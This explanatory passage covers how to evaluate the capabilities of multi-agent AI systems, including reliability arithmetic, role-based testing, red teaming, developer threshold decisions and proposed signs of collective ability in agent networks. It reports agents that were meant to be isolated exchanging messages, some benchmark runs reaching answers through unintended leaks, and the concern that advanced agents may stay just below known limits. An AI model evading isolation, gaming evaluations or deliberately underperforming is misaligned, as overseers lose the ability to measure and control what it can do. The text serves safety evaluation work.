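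A better orchestrator can also take a chain past the upper limit for single attempts. If three steps succeed 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, a chain with one attempt at each step can succeed at most 50% of the time. If the orchestrator instead allows three independent attempts at each step and checks the results perfectly, the steps succeed 99.9%, 99.2% and 87.5% of the time, and the chain succeeds 87% of the time. Similarly, a new tool that raises the weakest step's success rate from 50% to 99% raises the upper limit for single attempts from 50% to 80%.

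Interaction can also push a system below the lower limit. An agent that analyses clean figures correctly 80% of the time may do much worse with figures that another agent has summarised badly.

People can be wrong even about which agents belong to the system. After an incident in July 2026 involving OpenAI agents and the AI company Hugging Face, investigators from METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages. Any forecast that assumed they worked separately would have been wrong, even if it accurately estimated what each could do alone.

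### Testing parts in their roles

A component's average score on a general benchmark may have little to do with its job in the system. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) recommend role-based capability mapping instead. Testers break the work into steps, note which agents depend on which, and list the minimum abilities each role needs. They also look for single points of failure, functions that only one agent can perform.

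In the main example, a manufacturer's supply chain, the agent that forecasts demand has to read numbers from charts accurately. The agents that buy materials and plan production have to notice abnormal requests, such as an order ten times the usual size. The logistics agent has to check whether the factory could produce the amount it has been asked to ship.

Reid and colleagues suggest giving the forecasting agent the same number in several formats, such as "105K", "105,000" and "105.000,00", to find out which ones it misreads. Testers then plant a single wrong number in a simulation of the whole system and add up the cost in materials, overtime and transport. They couldn't work out that cost from the forecasting agent's error rate alone, because the cost also depends on whether the other agents catch the mistake.

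The report from Australia's Gradient Institute is mainly about agents that fail at useful work. A tester worried about dangerous abilities could use the same map in reverse, listing the roles a dangerous task requires and finding those that no available component can fill. Under either weakest-link rule, an unfilled role may be the only thing keeping the system below a threshold, so testers should repeat the test whenever a new tool might fill it.

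Testers can measure each step with correct input and again with the previous agent's actual output. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time with correct input and 70% with the previous agent's output, the handoff has reduced its successes by an eighth. Anchan and Sen used measurements of this kind in their successful prediction for the ledger task. Testing long chains takes a lot of data, though. To show with 95% confidence that a step fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

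Running an agent repeatedly on the same tasks shows how much a system could gain from extra attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds on half its runs overall. If it has a 50% chance on every task, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed on 87.5% of tasks. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest, extra attempts add nothing. Two runs per task can distinguish these cases, because both runs succeed on 25% of tasks in the first case and 50% in the second. Zhao also used repeated runs to study how the risk of failure changes during a task.

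Removing components shows which ones the system relies on, and swapping in weaker ones gives similar information. But testers who remove one agent at a time can underestimate the importance of agents that back each other up. Suppose a system needs one agent with a success rate of 80%, plus either of two agents with independent success rates of 90%. It succeeds 79% of the time. Without one of the backups, it still succeeds 72% of the time, so each backup looks almost unnecessary, but the system always fails if both are removed.

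Testers can also stop the agents from communicating, as Reid and colleagues suggest, to find out how much a system depends on its messages. If a team's score stays the same, its advantage over a single agent probably comes from extra attempts rather than cooperation.

### Testing the whole system

Testers can use all these measurements to help predict what a system can do, but they still need to test the system itself. Under the coverage rule, the weakest-link rules and chained reliability, a system can cross a threshold that none of its components could cross alone.

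The choice of orchestrator can determine a test's result. In the comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues, testers who tried only the automated frameworks would have greatly underestimated what GPT-5 could do when experts designed the division of labour. Safety tests should therefore use the best orchestrator available and as much computing power as a determined user could afford.

Even then, a failed test gives only limited assurance. If a system fails 20 independent runs in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to the orchestrator in the test. Evaluators could look further ahead by letting a person fill a role that the agents do badly. If the system then passes the threshold, it needs only one better component to pass without human help.

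Testers can't try every possible team. With five models and four roles, there are 625 ways to assign the models, before anyone varies the tools or the number of attempts. Tests of the parts can help by showing which combinations are most likely to be dangerous.

Reid and colleagues also recommend red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. The testers might withhold information from one agent, make a tool work only some of the time or add a malfunctioning agent. Because developers have deadlines, Reid and colleagues want red teams to be independent of them or rewarded for finding real problems.

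### What developers report

Developers sometimes publish scores for groups of agents. Anthropic reports in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that a multi-agent system scored 86.57% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, while the best single-agent setup scored 83.73%. dave-engineer (2025) describes an earlier search test in which Opus 4.5 directed other Claude models. These tests measure useful search abilities rather than dangerous ones.

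Anthropic found that some runs in the BrowseComp comparison had reached answers in unintended ways, and it corrected for this differently in the two systems. It reran 11 of the multi-agent system's problems with the leaks removed, and the system still answered 8 correctly. For the single agent, it marked 3 answers wrong without rerunning them. If it had also marked all 11 multi-agent answers wrong, the multi-agent system's lead would have been about 2.2 points instead of 2.8.

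Developers state their decisions about capability thresholds for individual models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) but not with novel ones (CB-2). thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's decision that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't.

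A decision about a model can rest on tests in which several copies work together, so readers can't tell from this wording how the companies tested their models. But the wording leaves open whether fifty Sol agents with a good orchestrator would meet the threshold that Sol alone does not meet.

Some of Anthropic's measures come closer to a test of the whole. The company looks for signs that AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's research and development, which depends on everything its staff and agents do together. It found no sustained doubling when it assessed Opus 5.5. In November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, cited a METR estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3 times, with an internal model. Such measures can detect combinations that nobody thought to test, but only once people are using them. The METR estimate is also too imprecise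 to show whether the pace has doubled.

Anthropic has also tested teams of people working with Claude Mythos 5.2 on biology tasks. According to the passages thezvi quotes, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Such tests can show what the model makes possible when people supply the skills it lacks. They are less informative about large groups of agents, which can make far more attempts than a human team.

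### Signs of collective ability

An open network of agents is harder to test because nobody assembles it and its members keep changing. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching such networks for signs of growing collective ability, though each sign could have an innocent explanation.

| Proposed sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The most capable groups of agents complete increasingly complex tasks | One member has improved and could do the tasks alone |
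| New collaborations produce new kinds of ability more often | Observers have started testing for more abilities |
| A stable group of agents exchanges a lot of information and acts as an "intelligence core" | The agents are doing routine work, such as payroll |

They also recommend checking for sudden jumps in problem-solving, especially when the agents are gathering resources and coordinating more closely. They argue that some of the criteria should be secret, because advanced agents may learn to stay just below a known limit. Tracking groups is also difficult because agents can be deleted, restarted or copied, and can create other agents.

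Tomašev and colleagues don't test these signs on a real network or suggest numerical limits. The first sign seems the most useful because it measures what agents accomplish, while the pattern of their messages is only indirect evidence. MAKER's agents, for example, completed their million-step puzzle without discussing anything. An observer could have detected that system by tracking the length of completed tasks, but probably not by looking for a dense cluster of messages.
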